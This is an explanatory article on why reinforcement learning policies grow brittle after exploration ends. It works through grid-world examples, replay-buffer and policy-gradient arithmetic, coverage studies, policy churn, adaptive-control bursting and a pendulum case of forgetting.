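# Why reinforcement learning policies become brittle when exploration ends

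## Background: policies, exploration and the states an agent visits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and video games better than people do, to control robots and to tune language models. Many of these agents are brittle, meaning that they score well on the task they practised but fail after a small disturbance, such as a shove, an odd starting position or a few altered pixels.

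One explanation of this brittleness starts from the fact that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Its actions determine which situations it encounters, so once it has settled on one way of acting, it may encounter few of them.

### A small grid world

An agent moves on a grid of three rows and five columns. The squares are labelled T1 to T5 in the top row, M1 to M5 in the middle row and B1 to B5 in the bottom row. The agent starts at M1, on the left, and has to reach M5, on the right. Each square is a *state*. In each state the agent has four *actions* (up, down, left and right), and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Entering M5 earns a *reward* of 1 and every other move earns 0. One run from start to goal is an *episode*. Every episode here begins at M1, but a designer could instead draw the first square at random from a *starting-state distribution*,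 which gives the probability of starting in each square.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. With a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability, π(a|s).

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

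The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route along the middle row takes four moves and has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour through the top row takes six moves and has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The *value function* V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. The *Q-value* Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows π. If π takes a shortest route to the goal from every square, V(M1) and Q(M1, right) are both 0.729, and Q(M1, up) is 0.59. An agent that had the exact Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. In practice it has to estimate them from experience, and it has no direct experience of states it has never entered.

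### The policy determines the data

The *state-visitation distribution* of a policy is the share of time an agent following it spends in each state. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) call it the on-policy distribution and define it as the proportion of time spent in each state as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Under the straight-line policy, the agent spends a quarter of its time in each of M1, M2, M3 and M4, and none in the ten squares of the other two rows.

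Theorists often prefer a discounted version, the one that *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. With pₜ(s) for the probability that an agent following π is in state s after t moves, it comes to:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s) + \gamma\, p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \dots\right]$$

Here p₀ is the starting-state distribution. The powers of γ give earlier moves more weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. For the straight-line policy with γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 for M1, 0.09 for M2, 0.081 for M3 and 0.073 for M4. The remaining 0.656 goes to M5, if we assume the agent stays at the goal forever once it arrives. T3 gets zero under either definition.

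If the agent instead follows the policy that goes up at M1, along the top row and down at the end, it spends a sixth of its time in each of M1 and the five top squares and no longer visits M2, M3 or M4. The environment is the same, but the two sets of training data have only one square in common.

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it learns from, whereas a classifier learning to tell cats from dogs gets the same photographs however badly it does. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described this difference as an obstacle to using neural networks in reinforcement learning, since most deep learning methods assume that the data distribution stays fixed. They noted that if moving left currently looks best, the training samples come mostly from the left-hand side, but if the estimate changes to favor moving right,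 the samples then come mostly from the right. They feared that this could create feedback loops that trap the network in a poor solution or make its parameters diverge.

### Exploration

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action it currently believes is best, and *explores* when it tries other actions to learn about them. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) compares this choice to that of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who has memorised one route to the supermarket. Taking that route every time is safe, but the newcomer will never find a shorter one.

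The simplest way to keep exploring is the ε-greedy rule, which mixes the current policy with random choice:

$$\pi_\epsilon(a\mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}$$

|A| is the number of actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. In the grid, about 73% of episodes then run straight from M1 to M5 without a single deviation. At ε = 0.01 the figure is 97%. At ε = 1 the agent wanders at random and sooner or later enters every square.

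An *entropy bonus* works through the reward instead. *Policy entropy* measures how random the policy's choices are in a state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39, the ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.35, and a deterministic policy has an entropy of zero. The designer adds a bonus of α times the entropy to what the agent maximises, which rewards randomness. How random the policy remains depends on α and on the gaps between Q-values. For a single choice with fixed Q-values, the best policy under the bonus picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). At M1, where going right has a Q-value of 0.729 and going up 0.59, α = 0.1 makes right about four times as likely as up. With α = 0.01, right is about a million times as likely, so the agent has practically stopped exploring there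 despite the bonus.

Other methods reward the agent for novelty. In one version that Weltevrede and colleagues describe, the extra reward for taking an action in a state is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action there, so the hundredth try brings a tenth of the extra reward of the first.

### Learning from new data and from old

*On-policy* learning uses only data that the current policy has produced. *Off-policy* learning can also use data from other policies or from earlier versions of the same one. The difference comes down to one term in the update rule. Suppose the agent moves right from M2 to M3 and then, exploring, goes up. Plaat sets out the two standard ways to revise the estimate of Q(M2, right):

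- SARSA, an on-policy method, moves the estimate toward r + γQ(M3, up), because up is what the agent did next. With the values of the shortest-route policy that target is 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66.
- Q-learning, an off-policy method, moves it toward r + γ maxₐ Q(M3, a), the value of the best action at M3 whatever the agent did there. That target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The Q-learning target ignores the agent's next choice, so it matters little who made that choice or when, and the agent can store its experience and learn from it again. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the agent trains on random batches drawn from it. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for using one: the agent can use each transition in many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and the training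 data average over many past behaviours instead of following the latest one. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) adds that replay lets the agent learn from rare experiences more than once. Its method, which draws transitions by priority instead of uniformly, did better than uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

A buffer has a finite size, though. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames and kept the latest million in the buffer. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there. So by frame two million, the buffer contained nothing from the period when the agent had acted most randomly.

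### Why an update in one state changes the others

The grid world has few enough states for a table with one entry per state and action. Changing one entry does not affect the others. Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table. For example, a single greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the size Mnih and colleagues used, can take 256 to the power of 7,056 different values. The agent therefore needs a function, usually a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers, or weights, than there are states. Each weight affects the output in many states.

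A function with one weight, w, can show the effect. The estimated value of a square is w times its column number, and w starts at 0. At M4 the agent finds that the true value is 1, since the next move earns the reward. Gradient descent changes w by the step size times the error times the column number, so with a step size of 0.05 the new weight is 0.05 × 1 × 4 = 0.2. The estimate for M4 rises from 0 to 0.8. The estimates for T4 and B4 also rise to 0.8, and the one for T1 rises to 0.2, although the agent has visited none of these squares.

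The spillover helps here because the true value of T4 is 0.9. If T4 contained a pit, the estimate would be badly wrong, and no amount of further data from the middle row would reveal the error. A real network has many more weights and spreads its updates in ways that are harder to predict. The spread can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill when training continues on data that no longer require it.

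Three algorithms recur in the experiments on brittleness.

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) is the system of Mnih and colleagues. A network takes in the last four frames of a game and puts out one Q-value per action; it learns off-policy from a replay buffer and explores by the ε-greedy rule.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is an on-policy *actor-critic* method, meaning that it trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). It collects a fresh batch of data with the current policy, improves the policy while limiting how far the action probabilities move, and then discards the batch.
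- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy actor-critic method that learns from a replay buffer and maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Engineers use it mainly where actions are continuous, as with the torques of a robot's joints.

### What a perturbation changes

The word *perturbation* covers disturbances that work in quite different ways.

| Perturbation | What it changes | Example in the grid |
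|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's actual situation | A gust carries the agent from M3 to T3 |
| Observation | The policy's input, but not the situation | The agent stands in M3 and its sensor reports T3 |
| Action | The move that takes effect | The policy picks right and a slipping wheel takes the agent up |
| Dynamics | The rule that leads from state and action to the next state | The floor ices over and each move carries the agent two squares |

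*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts research on generalisation in a similar way, by which part of the problem a method alters: the observations, the rewards, the transition probabilities or the policy's choice of action. The same alteration can be used during training to make a policy more robust, or afterwards to test it. The survey groups changes to the state with changes to the observation, but the distinction matters for brittleness. A gust actually moves the agent to T3, where it needs a suitable action, whereas a sensor error leaves it in M3, and any trouble comes from acting as if it were somewhere else.

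It also matters whether a test puts the agent in a new state of the same environment or in a new environment. To distinguish the two, Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy would have a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. Their main test bed is Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the doorways, the goal and the agent's starting position vary between layouts. A test layout counts as reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training layout, so only the agent's position and orientation can differ.

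In the small grid, T3 is reachable even if the trained agent never goes there, but moving the goal to B5 would create a different environment. *Out-of-trajectory generalisation* means acting well in states like T3, which are in the same environment but outside the agent's usual paths. Failure in these states is more directly related to exploration than failure in a new maze, because the agent could have practised in T3 but did not.

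### The argument in four premises

Training reaches *convergence* when the policy has settled and its returns on the training task no longer rise. The claim that convergence makes a policy brittle depends on four premises, all of which must hold.

1. **Exploitation narrows the data.** As the agent explores less and takes its preferred actions more, its state-visitation distribution concentrates on the states along its preferred paths, and its training data follow. In the grid, the middle row crowds out the other two.
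2. **Narrow data leave the policy unreliable elsewhere.** In states that the data no longer cover, the agent may never have learned what to do, or may have forgotten it. It may also have come to rely on *policy confounding*, a correlation between observations and outcomes that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy.
3. **Small perturbations lead elsewhere.** A gust, a slip or a misread sensor is enough to take the agent from a state it visits often to one it hardly ever visits. From M3 to T3 is a single square.
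4. **The agent then fails to recover.** Once off its path it acts badly enough that it neither returns to familiar states nor reaches the goal some other way. This counts against the policy only where the new state is *controllable*, meaning that some known policy could still succeed from it. An agent that a gust has dropped into a pit with no way out shows nothing about how well it learned.

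## How the end of exploration narrows the data

The first premise is that an agent's training data narrow as its exploration ends. In the simplest case, arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose the best route to a goal takes 20 steps, the agent already knows the route, and it picks among four actions by the ε-greedy rule. A quarter of its random choices happen to be the greedy action, so at each step it leaves the route with probability 0.75ε. An episode then contains at least one deviation with probability

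$$1-(1-0.75\,\epsilon)^{20}$$

| ε | Deviation at a given step | Episodes with a deviation | Two in a row from a given step | Three in a row from a given step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 79% | 0.56% | 0.042% |
| 0.01 | 0.75% | 14% | 0.0056% | 0.00004% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When ε falls tenfold, single deviations become ten times rarer, pairs a hundred times rarer and triples a thousand times rarer. A 20-step episode has 19 places where a pair can begin, so the agent makes about one pair in every nine episodes at ε = 0.1 and one in every 940 at ε = 0.01. If the greedy policy steers back to the route after each slip, only a run of slips takes the agent far from it. States far from the route therefore vanish from the data first, while states next to it linger. (Where the environment does the carrying, as on a steep slope, one slip can be enough to reach a distant state.)

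### How long a replay buffer delays the narrowing

An off-policy agent keeps training on the old transitions in its replay buffer until new ones overwrite them, oldest first. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) estimates that N transitions collected under the ε-greedy rule include about εN random actions.

A buffer with room for 10,000 transitions holds 500 of the 20-step episodes. At ε = 0.1, these contain about 1,000 random actions, of which 750 leave the route, and about 53 cases of two deviations in a row. If the designer then sets ε to 0, half of this exploratory data is gone after 250 more episodes and all of it after 500. From then on, if the environment is deterministic, every training batch comes from the one route. Lowering ε to 0.01 instead leaves about 75 off-route actions in the buffer but, on average, only half a case of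 two in a row, so much of the time the agent has no example of a state two deviations from the route.

A larger buffer lengthens the delay. Fedus and colleagues calculate that with the standard million transitions and one update per four steps, the oldest data come from a policy 250,000 updates old. But the delay still ends, and de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* that an agent cannot recover experiences it has discarded. They argue that the rule for what to keep should therefore protect future coverage of states and actions. They focus on robots, where exploration causes wear and damage, so engineers have good reason to stop it early.

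Keeping old data can lower scores, however. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games and varied the age of the oldest policy whose data stayed in a fixed-size buffer. With a buffer of a million transitions, cutting the maximum age from 250,000 updates to 25,000 raised the median score by 17%, and raising it to 2.5 million lowered the score by 57%. They suggest that an improving agent spends more time in high-scoring parts of the game, where better value estimates help. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards, were exceptions. With a buffer of ten million transitions, performance on these two games dropped when the agent lost its older data. So on most of the games, a designer who tunes for the training score has a reason to let the data narrow.

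An agent also doesn't necessarily learn from what its buffer contains. Glen Berseth, of the Université de Montréal, compared learned policies with the best 5% of the experience their agents had recently collected. DQN performed far below that level on several games, although the better episodes were still in its buffer. Longer training did not close the gap, and adding a novelty bonus widened it. In the example, exploratory data can therefore help for at most 500 episodes, and perhaps for fewer.

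### Why likely actions become likelier

With the ε-greedy rule, a designer decides when the randomness ends. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the randomness is part of the policy, and learning itself reduces it.

Such a method typically gives each action in each state an adjustable score θ(s, a), its *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

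Consider first a problem with a single state, which theorists call a bandit. Action a pays r(a), and the expected reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b). A small rise in θ(a) increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and decreases each other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up what these changes do to J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-J\big]$$

Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to this quantity. The bracket is positive for an action that has a higher reward than the current average. The factor in front makes the change larger if the action is already likely.

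Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. J is 0.8, and the three gradients are 0.1, 0.06 and −0.16. After one update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The first action's lead over the second has grown, although the two are equally good. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when two options are equally good, continuous gradient ascent keeps raising the ratio of the initially likelier option's probability to the other's. Their proof is for weights on whole policies, but the mathematics is the same for single actions. Such ties are common. For example, if the goal of the small grid were B5, five routes from M1 would be equally short.

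The same factor can temporarily give a worse action a larger gradient than a better one. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. J is 0.149, so the best action has a gradient of 0.0085 and the second-best has one of 0.038, more than four times as large. With exact gradients, the policy eventually reaches the best action, and Mei and colleagues show that its shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But the policy may become almost deterministic on the way. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) gives a bandit with K actions whose best action starts with a small probability x. Before an on-policy learner reaches the best action, it has to pass through a policy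 that puts all but roughly x^(K−1) of its probability on a worse one. With four actions and x = 0.1, that leaves a probability on the order of a thousandth for all the other actions combined.

For problems with many states, Mei and colleagues give the general form:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here V is the expected return from the starting-state distribution, and the *advantage* A is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The new factor is the state-visitation distribution, which weights each state's advantages by the share of time the agent spends there. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in a state, the advantages there get a weight of one thousandth in the gradient. As the policy concentrates on its route, it learns more slowly about other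 states.

Real agents estimate gradients from the actions they sample instead of computing them exactly, and this can strengthen the loop. Most algorithms subtract a *baseline* from the reward before updating, so a sampled action becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Even the worse action's reward is above that baseline, so each time the agent tries it, the agent becomes more likely to try it again. They call this *committal* behaviour. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the agent settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% or 22% of runs, depending on the step size.

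These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update by the probability of the sampled action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) compares algorithms by their *committal rate*, which is defined for an agent that samples the same action at every step. If the total probability of the other actions then falls like 1/t^α, the rate is α. With the ordinary policy gradient and rewards above the baseline, that probability falls like 1/t, slowly enough that in practice the agent eventually samples another action. With the natural gradient it falls exponentially, so there is a real chance that the agent never does.

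The loop therefore depends partly on design choices. In the two-action example, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes both possible updates raise the probability of the better action. Chung and colleagues also ran a three-action problem with two baselines that gave equally noisy gradients. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became deterministic, sometimes settling on a worse action. With the higher one, it stayed random for longer and all 15 runs found the best action. Drawing actions from a separate policy that tries every action often enough also breaks the loop.

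A policy can find the best action and still collect narrow data. Ju and Lan (2025) note in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* that many convergence proofs assume the agent keeps trying every action, but that this assumption can fail for on-policy methods that lack a term rewarding randomness, because the policy may converge to a deterministic one. They add that theorists understand state exploration much less well than action exploration, since an agent can influence which states it enters only through its actions. *ENVS* (2026) describes how the narrowing also compounds in language models, where each update samples from a policy that the previous update already narrowed.

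### State coverage measured during training

The calculations so far concern idealised agents. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, measured the narrowing in agents trained with PPO on two standard control tasks. In one of these, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Mráz and Biedenkapp divided each of these four numbers into 12 intervals, which makes 20,736 cells, and counted how many the agent entered in each third of a run of 150,000 steps. Over ten runs with one fixed pole length, the agent entered an average of 6.45% of the cells (about 1,340) in the first third, 0.57% in the second and 0.27% (about 56) in the last. After the first third, it discovered almost no new cells.

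Coverage narrowed less in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. On a similar grid of four joint angles, it fell from about 10–13% in the first third of the million training steps to 3–5% in the last third. PPO discards each batch after using it, so these figures describe the training data as well as the behaviour.

They do not show how much of the narrowing comes from the end of exploration and how much from learning the task, however. A falling pole passes through many angles and speeds, whereas a balanced one stays close to upright, so an agent that has learned the task would visit fewer cells even if it still chose some actions at random. The BipedalWalker results may reflect the same effect. Agents trained with a fixed payload covered 12.5% of the joint-angle grid over the whole run and had an average return of 142, while agents whose payload moved back and forth during each episode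 covered 11.0% and had an average return of 177. The difference in coverage was not statistically significant, and Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest that the fixed-payload agents may have converged more slowly.

Varying the task did not widen coverage. CartPole agents that practised with 61 different pole lengths entered about as many cells as those that practised with one. Running eight copies of the environment at once changed coverage by less than half a percentage point. The correlation between coverage and robustness to new pole lengths was only 0.21. Agents trained with a fixed length in each episode tended to get worse on unusually long poles from about the middle of training, and varying the length within episodes limited this decline without increasing coverage. Because these tests changed the dynamics, they provide little evidence about how an agent copes when pushed into an unfamiliar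 state, but they do show that the number of states visited is an incomplete guide to brittleness.

Atari frames have too many pixels to divide into a grid directly, so *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) first projects each batch onto two dimensions and then counts the occupied cells. In its experiments, collecting data from more copies of the game at once improved PPO's final performance more than collecting longer stretches from each copy.

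Coverage can also hide narrowing, because a state visited once counts the same as one visited a thousand times. *SUN* (2026), which introduces a method for seeking out novel states, therefore also reports visitation entropy, which uses the formula for policy entropy with the share of time spent in each state in place of action probabilities. Every method reached full coverage in its grid worlds, but their entropies differed substantially. Suppose that in 10,000 moves in the small grid, the agent makes one detour through the top row and one through the bottom row, and otherwise goes straight to the goal. Its coverage is complete, but its visitation entropy is only 1.40. An agent that never leaves the middle row has an entropy of 1.39, and one that spends equal time in all 14 squares before the goal has an entropy of 2.64.

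### What keeps the data broad

The 20-step calculation assumes a deterministic environment, a single starting state and a greedy policy that no longer changes. Real tasks often break one of these assumptions, so the data does not always narrow when exploration ends.

Randomness in the environment can substitute for some exploration. If a slippery floor replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one a tenth of the time, a fully greedy agent visits the same states as an agent with ε = 0.1 on a firm floor, and 79% of its 20-step routes contain a deviation. Backgammon's dice also add randomness. TD-Gammon, a superhuman backgammon program, learned on-policy by playing against itself. Mnih and colleagues report that when the same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, many researchers suspected that the dice had provided part of the exploration in backgammon. Randomness helps only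 if it moves the agent to new states, which the 61 pole lengths did not do.

Varying the starting states guarantees each of them a minimum share of the discounted state-visitation distribution, because that distribution includes the term (1 − γ)p₀(s) under every policy. If each episode of the small grid began in one of the 14 squares before the goal, drawn at random, then with γ = 0.9 each square would keep a share of at least 0.7%, however greedy the agent became. Without varied starts, even an agent that acts at random may not get far. In a four-room grid in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), a random agent with a fixed start left its first room less often than an agent that collected data more purposefully.

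Coverage can grow as a policy improves. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) repeatedly trained a robot policy on data from its own attempts and tracked the starting situations from which it succeeded. The area these situations spanned, after a projection onto fewer dimensions, rose from 79.7 to 85.6, 90.7 and 94.5 over three rounds. This area depends on the outermost successes, so a few unusual ones can enlarge it, and it doesn't measure coverage of the states in between. Still, the area grew where the premise predicts narrowing, and the paper describes shrinking coverage as a known failure in this setting.

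With an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy gives every action a positive probability, and Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to that policy instead of a deterministic one. But a small α leaves very little randomness, as with the choice at M1 in the small grid. If the greedy action's Q-value is 0.1 higher than that of the other three actions at every step of the 20-step route, the agent leaves the route on about half its steps with α = 0.1, but in only about one episode in 370 with α = 0.01.

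**Policy churn.** A greedy policy can also keep changing while its score stays the same. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the highest-valued action in a state. On 15 Atari games, the average was about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. The more than 50 practitioners they surveyed gave a median estimate of 1,000 updates to change the action in 10% of states, but DQN takes about one. In Pong, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states after the agent's performance had levelled off.

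Schaul and colleagues trace churn to noisy updates in a network where each update affects every state. When they replaced the deep network with a linear function, churn dropped sharply. If changes at different states were independent, a 10% churn rate would mean that two successive greedy policies agreed on every step of a 20-step route only 12% of the time. A rapid succession of greedy policies therefore produces broad data, even in a nearly deterministic game where any one of them would produce very narrow data.

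To see whether this matters, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN in four ways. The ordinary version used ε = 0.01. In the second, setting ε to 0 made little difference in many games, provided the agent still explored at random during the first 2% of training. The third kept ε but chose actions with a copy of the network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes lowered its scores. The fourth combined both changes, and its performance often collapsed completely.

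An ε of zero therefore doesn't prove that exploration has ended, at least for agents that choose actions by their Q-values. Actor-critic methods such as PPO may churn less because their action probabilities change more smoothly, but Schaul and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on them. They also expect churn to favour actions whose estimated values are already close to the best, which would leave clearly bad actions mostly untried and the states they lead to mostly unvisited. Churn also requires updates, so once training stops and the weights are fixed, the agent follows a single greedy policy and has only what it learned in training about the states off its route.

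## Forgetting how to act in states no longer visited

The second premise, that narrow data leave the policy unreliable in states the data don't cover, rests partly on catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites old skills. Control engineers encountered a version of this problem long before deep reinforcement learning, in linear systems where the algebra is exact.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

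An adaptive controller estimates the unknown coefficients of a machine while steering it, and chooses each command from its latest estimates. Like a reinforcement learning agent, it therefore influences its own data. Suppose each measurement is a weighted sum of several known signals, y = φθ, where the row φ holds the signals and the column θ holds the unknown coefficients. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, call a sequence of signals *persistently exciting* if there are a window length N and positive numbers α and β such that, for every starting step j,

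$$\alpha I \;\le\; \sum_{k=j}^{j+N} \phi_k^{\top}\phi_k \;\le\; \beta I$$

The left-hand inequality means that every window contains at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the coefficients. In one of their examples, the condition fails because two signals are always equal. The true coefficients are 0.4 and 1.4, but the measurements depend only on their sum. Estimates that start at zero stay equal to each other, so the closest they can get is 0.9 each. These estimates predict every measurement perfectly, but if the signals were ever 1 and −1, they would predict 0 when the true value is −1. Goel and colleagues prove that the prediction error on incoming data goes to zero with or without persistent excitation, so the error can be small even when the coefficient estimates are wrong.

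Recursive least squares is a standard way to update such estimates one measurement at a time. To keep up with a machine whose coefficients change, it gives a measurement that is i steps old a weight of λ^i, where the *forgetting factor* λ is slightly below 1. It also maintains a matrix P, which expresses how uncertain the estimates are and determines how far the next measurement moves them:

$$P_{k+1}^{-1} = \lambda P_k^{-1} + \phi_k^{\top}\phi_k$$

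The first term discounts old information and the second adds new information. In a direction where the signals are always zero, only the discount applies, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step. With λ = 0.99, the uncertainty is about 152 times as large after 500 steps.

With a single coefficient and a signal fixed at 1, P settles at 1 − λ = 0.01, and each measurement moves the estimate 1% of the way toward the value it implies. If the signal drops to zero for 500 steps, P rises to 1.52. When the signal returns, the first measurement moves the estimate 61% of the way, so most of its sensor noise, which used to average out, enters the estimate. This is usually called estimator windup, the term also used in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020).

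In an adaptive controller, windup can produce a cycle. When the machine is well regulated, its signals vary little and so carry little information. Uncertainty grows, noise pushes the estimates away from the truth, and eventually the controller acts on estimates bad enough to destabilise the machine. The resulting wild swings in output excite every direction again, so the estimates recover and the machine settles down until the cycle repeats. Brian Anderson analysed this *bursting* in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) includes it among the failures that engineers had to explain and remedy before they could trust adaptive control.

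Weak excitation is not the only possible cause. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example where the machine has a constant push, a, that the controller's model leaves out:

$$y(t+1) = \theta_0\, y(t) + a + u(t)$$

Here u is the command and y is the output. With a target of 1, θ₀ = 1.5 and a = 0.9, the system can settle at exactly the right output even though the controller estimates θ₀ as 2.4. This equilibrium is barely stable. If a exceeds about 0.95, small deviations grow and the output bursts repeatedly. Åström also shows that sensor noise can cause bursts by entering the controller's coefficients.

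Neural networks are more vulnerable to forgetting than these estimators. An update in a visited state can immediately change a network's outputs in unvisited states, whereas recursive least squares leaves its estimate along an unexcited direction unchanged until a signal arrives in that direction.

### A pendulum policy that lost one way up

de Bruin and colleagues observed this happening in a simulated pendulum. The pendulum starts out hanging down, and its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent must swing it to one side to build up momentum before swinging it up the other way and balancing it at the top. Clockwise and anticlockwise solutions earn the same reward. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method whose actor puts out one continuous action (here a motor voltage), to which the designer adds noise for exploration.

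Each episode lasted four seconds, or 200 steps, and the buffer held the latest 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes. The exploration noise shrank until episode 500, when it reached 10% of its initial amplitude, and stayed at that level. To follow one run closely, de Bruin and colleagues plotted the policy over the whole range of angles and speeds:

- **Episode 100.** Early exploration had filled the buffer with varied data. The policy could swing the pendulum up and balance it in both directions, although it favoured one.
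- **Episode 390.** The favoured direction had not changed for almost 300 episodes, and the data had concentrated around it. Updates that refined this path had removed the ability to swing up the other way.
- **Episode 507.** The favoured direction had switched several times in quick succession, and the policy could no longer balance the pendulum.

As long as the agent kept to its favoured side, forgetting the other did not reduce its reward. But both sides were equally good, so its preference could easily flip during training. When it did, the agent entered states on which its critic had not trained for a long time, and the critic's poor estimates there gave the actor bad gradients. The small buffer's contents also changed quickly, which destabilised learning further.

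These three episodes were chosen to illustrate the effect, but the averages over 50 runs show the same pattern. With the 50-episode buffer, performance got worse as exploration faded. Agents that kept every transition, and replayed those with large errors more often, very reliably found a near-optimal policy. Further comparisons showed that the difference came mainly from which transitions the agents kept, rather than how they sampled them.

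To test whether narrow data were to blame, de Bruin and colleagues replaced the state or action in between 5% and 100% of transitions with a random one before storing them, using the simulator to work out what would have followed. On the pendulum, replacing some of the transitions made learning much more stable, whether they varied the states or the actions, and helped most when the buffer was small. Because the algorithm and the exploration schedule stayed the same, this is good evidence that narrow data caused much of the decline.

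Adding data from random states significantly lowered performance on a second task, in which four electromagnets move a steel ball along a track to a fixed position. An agent that kept only its last 50 episodes did better than one that kept everything. The magnets' pull varies sharply with the ball's position, so the networks have to be very accurate in the states the agent visits. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that having to account for all the other states reduces this accuracy. Even much larger networks trained on all the data did worse than small ones trained on recent data. Adding random actions in the visited states did less harm than adding random states, and in the right proportion it helped slightly.

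These scores come from the ordinary task and don't measure how either agent would cope if someone knocked the ball to an unfamiliar position. An agent trained on narrow data could therefore score higher and still be more brittle.

The value of broad data also depended on the algorithm and on how often the agent acted. When de Bruin and colleagues trained DQN on the pendulum task with the motor command divided into 15 discrete levels, more uniform data made its performance worse, although it improved DDPG's. DQN only needs the best action to have the highest estimated value, whereas DDPG updates its actor using the slope of the critic, so that slope must be accurate. On the ball task, raising the control rate from 50 to 200 decisions per second made the buffer of recent data go from the best option to the worst. At that rate, 10,000 transitions cover only 12.5 episodes.

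### Returning to forgotten catastrophes

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows the consequences in a very simple environment. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, it moves 0.01 up or down, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it passes either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A good policy moves the agent up when it is below some threshold and down when it is above.

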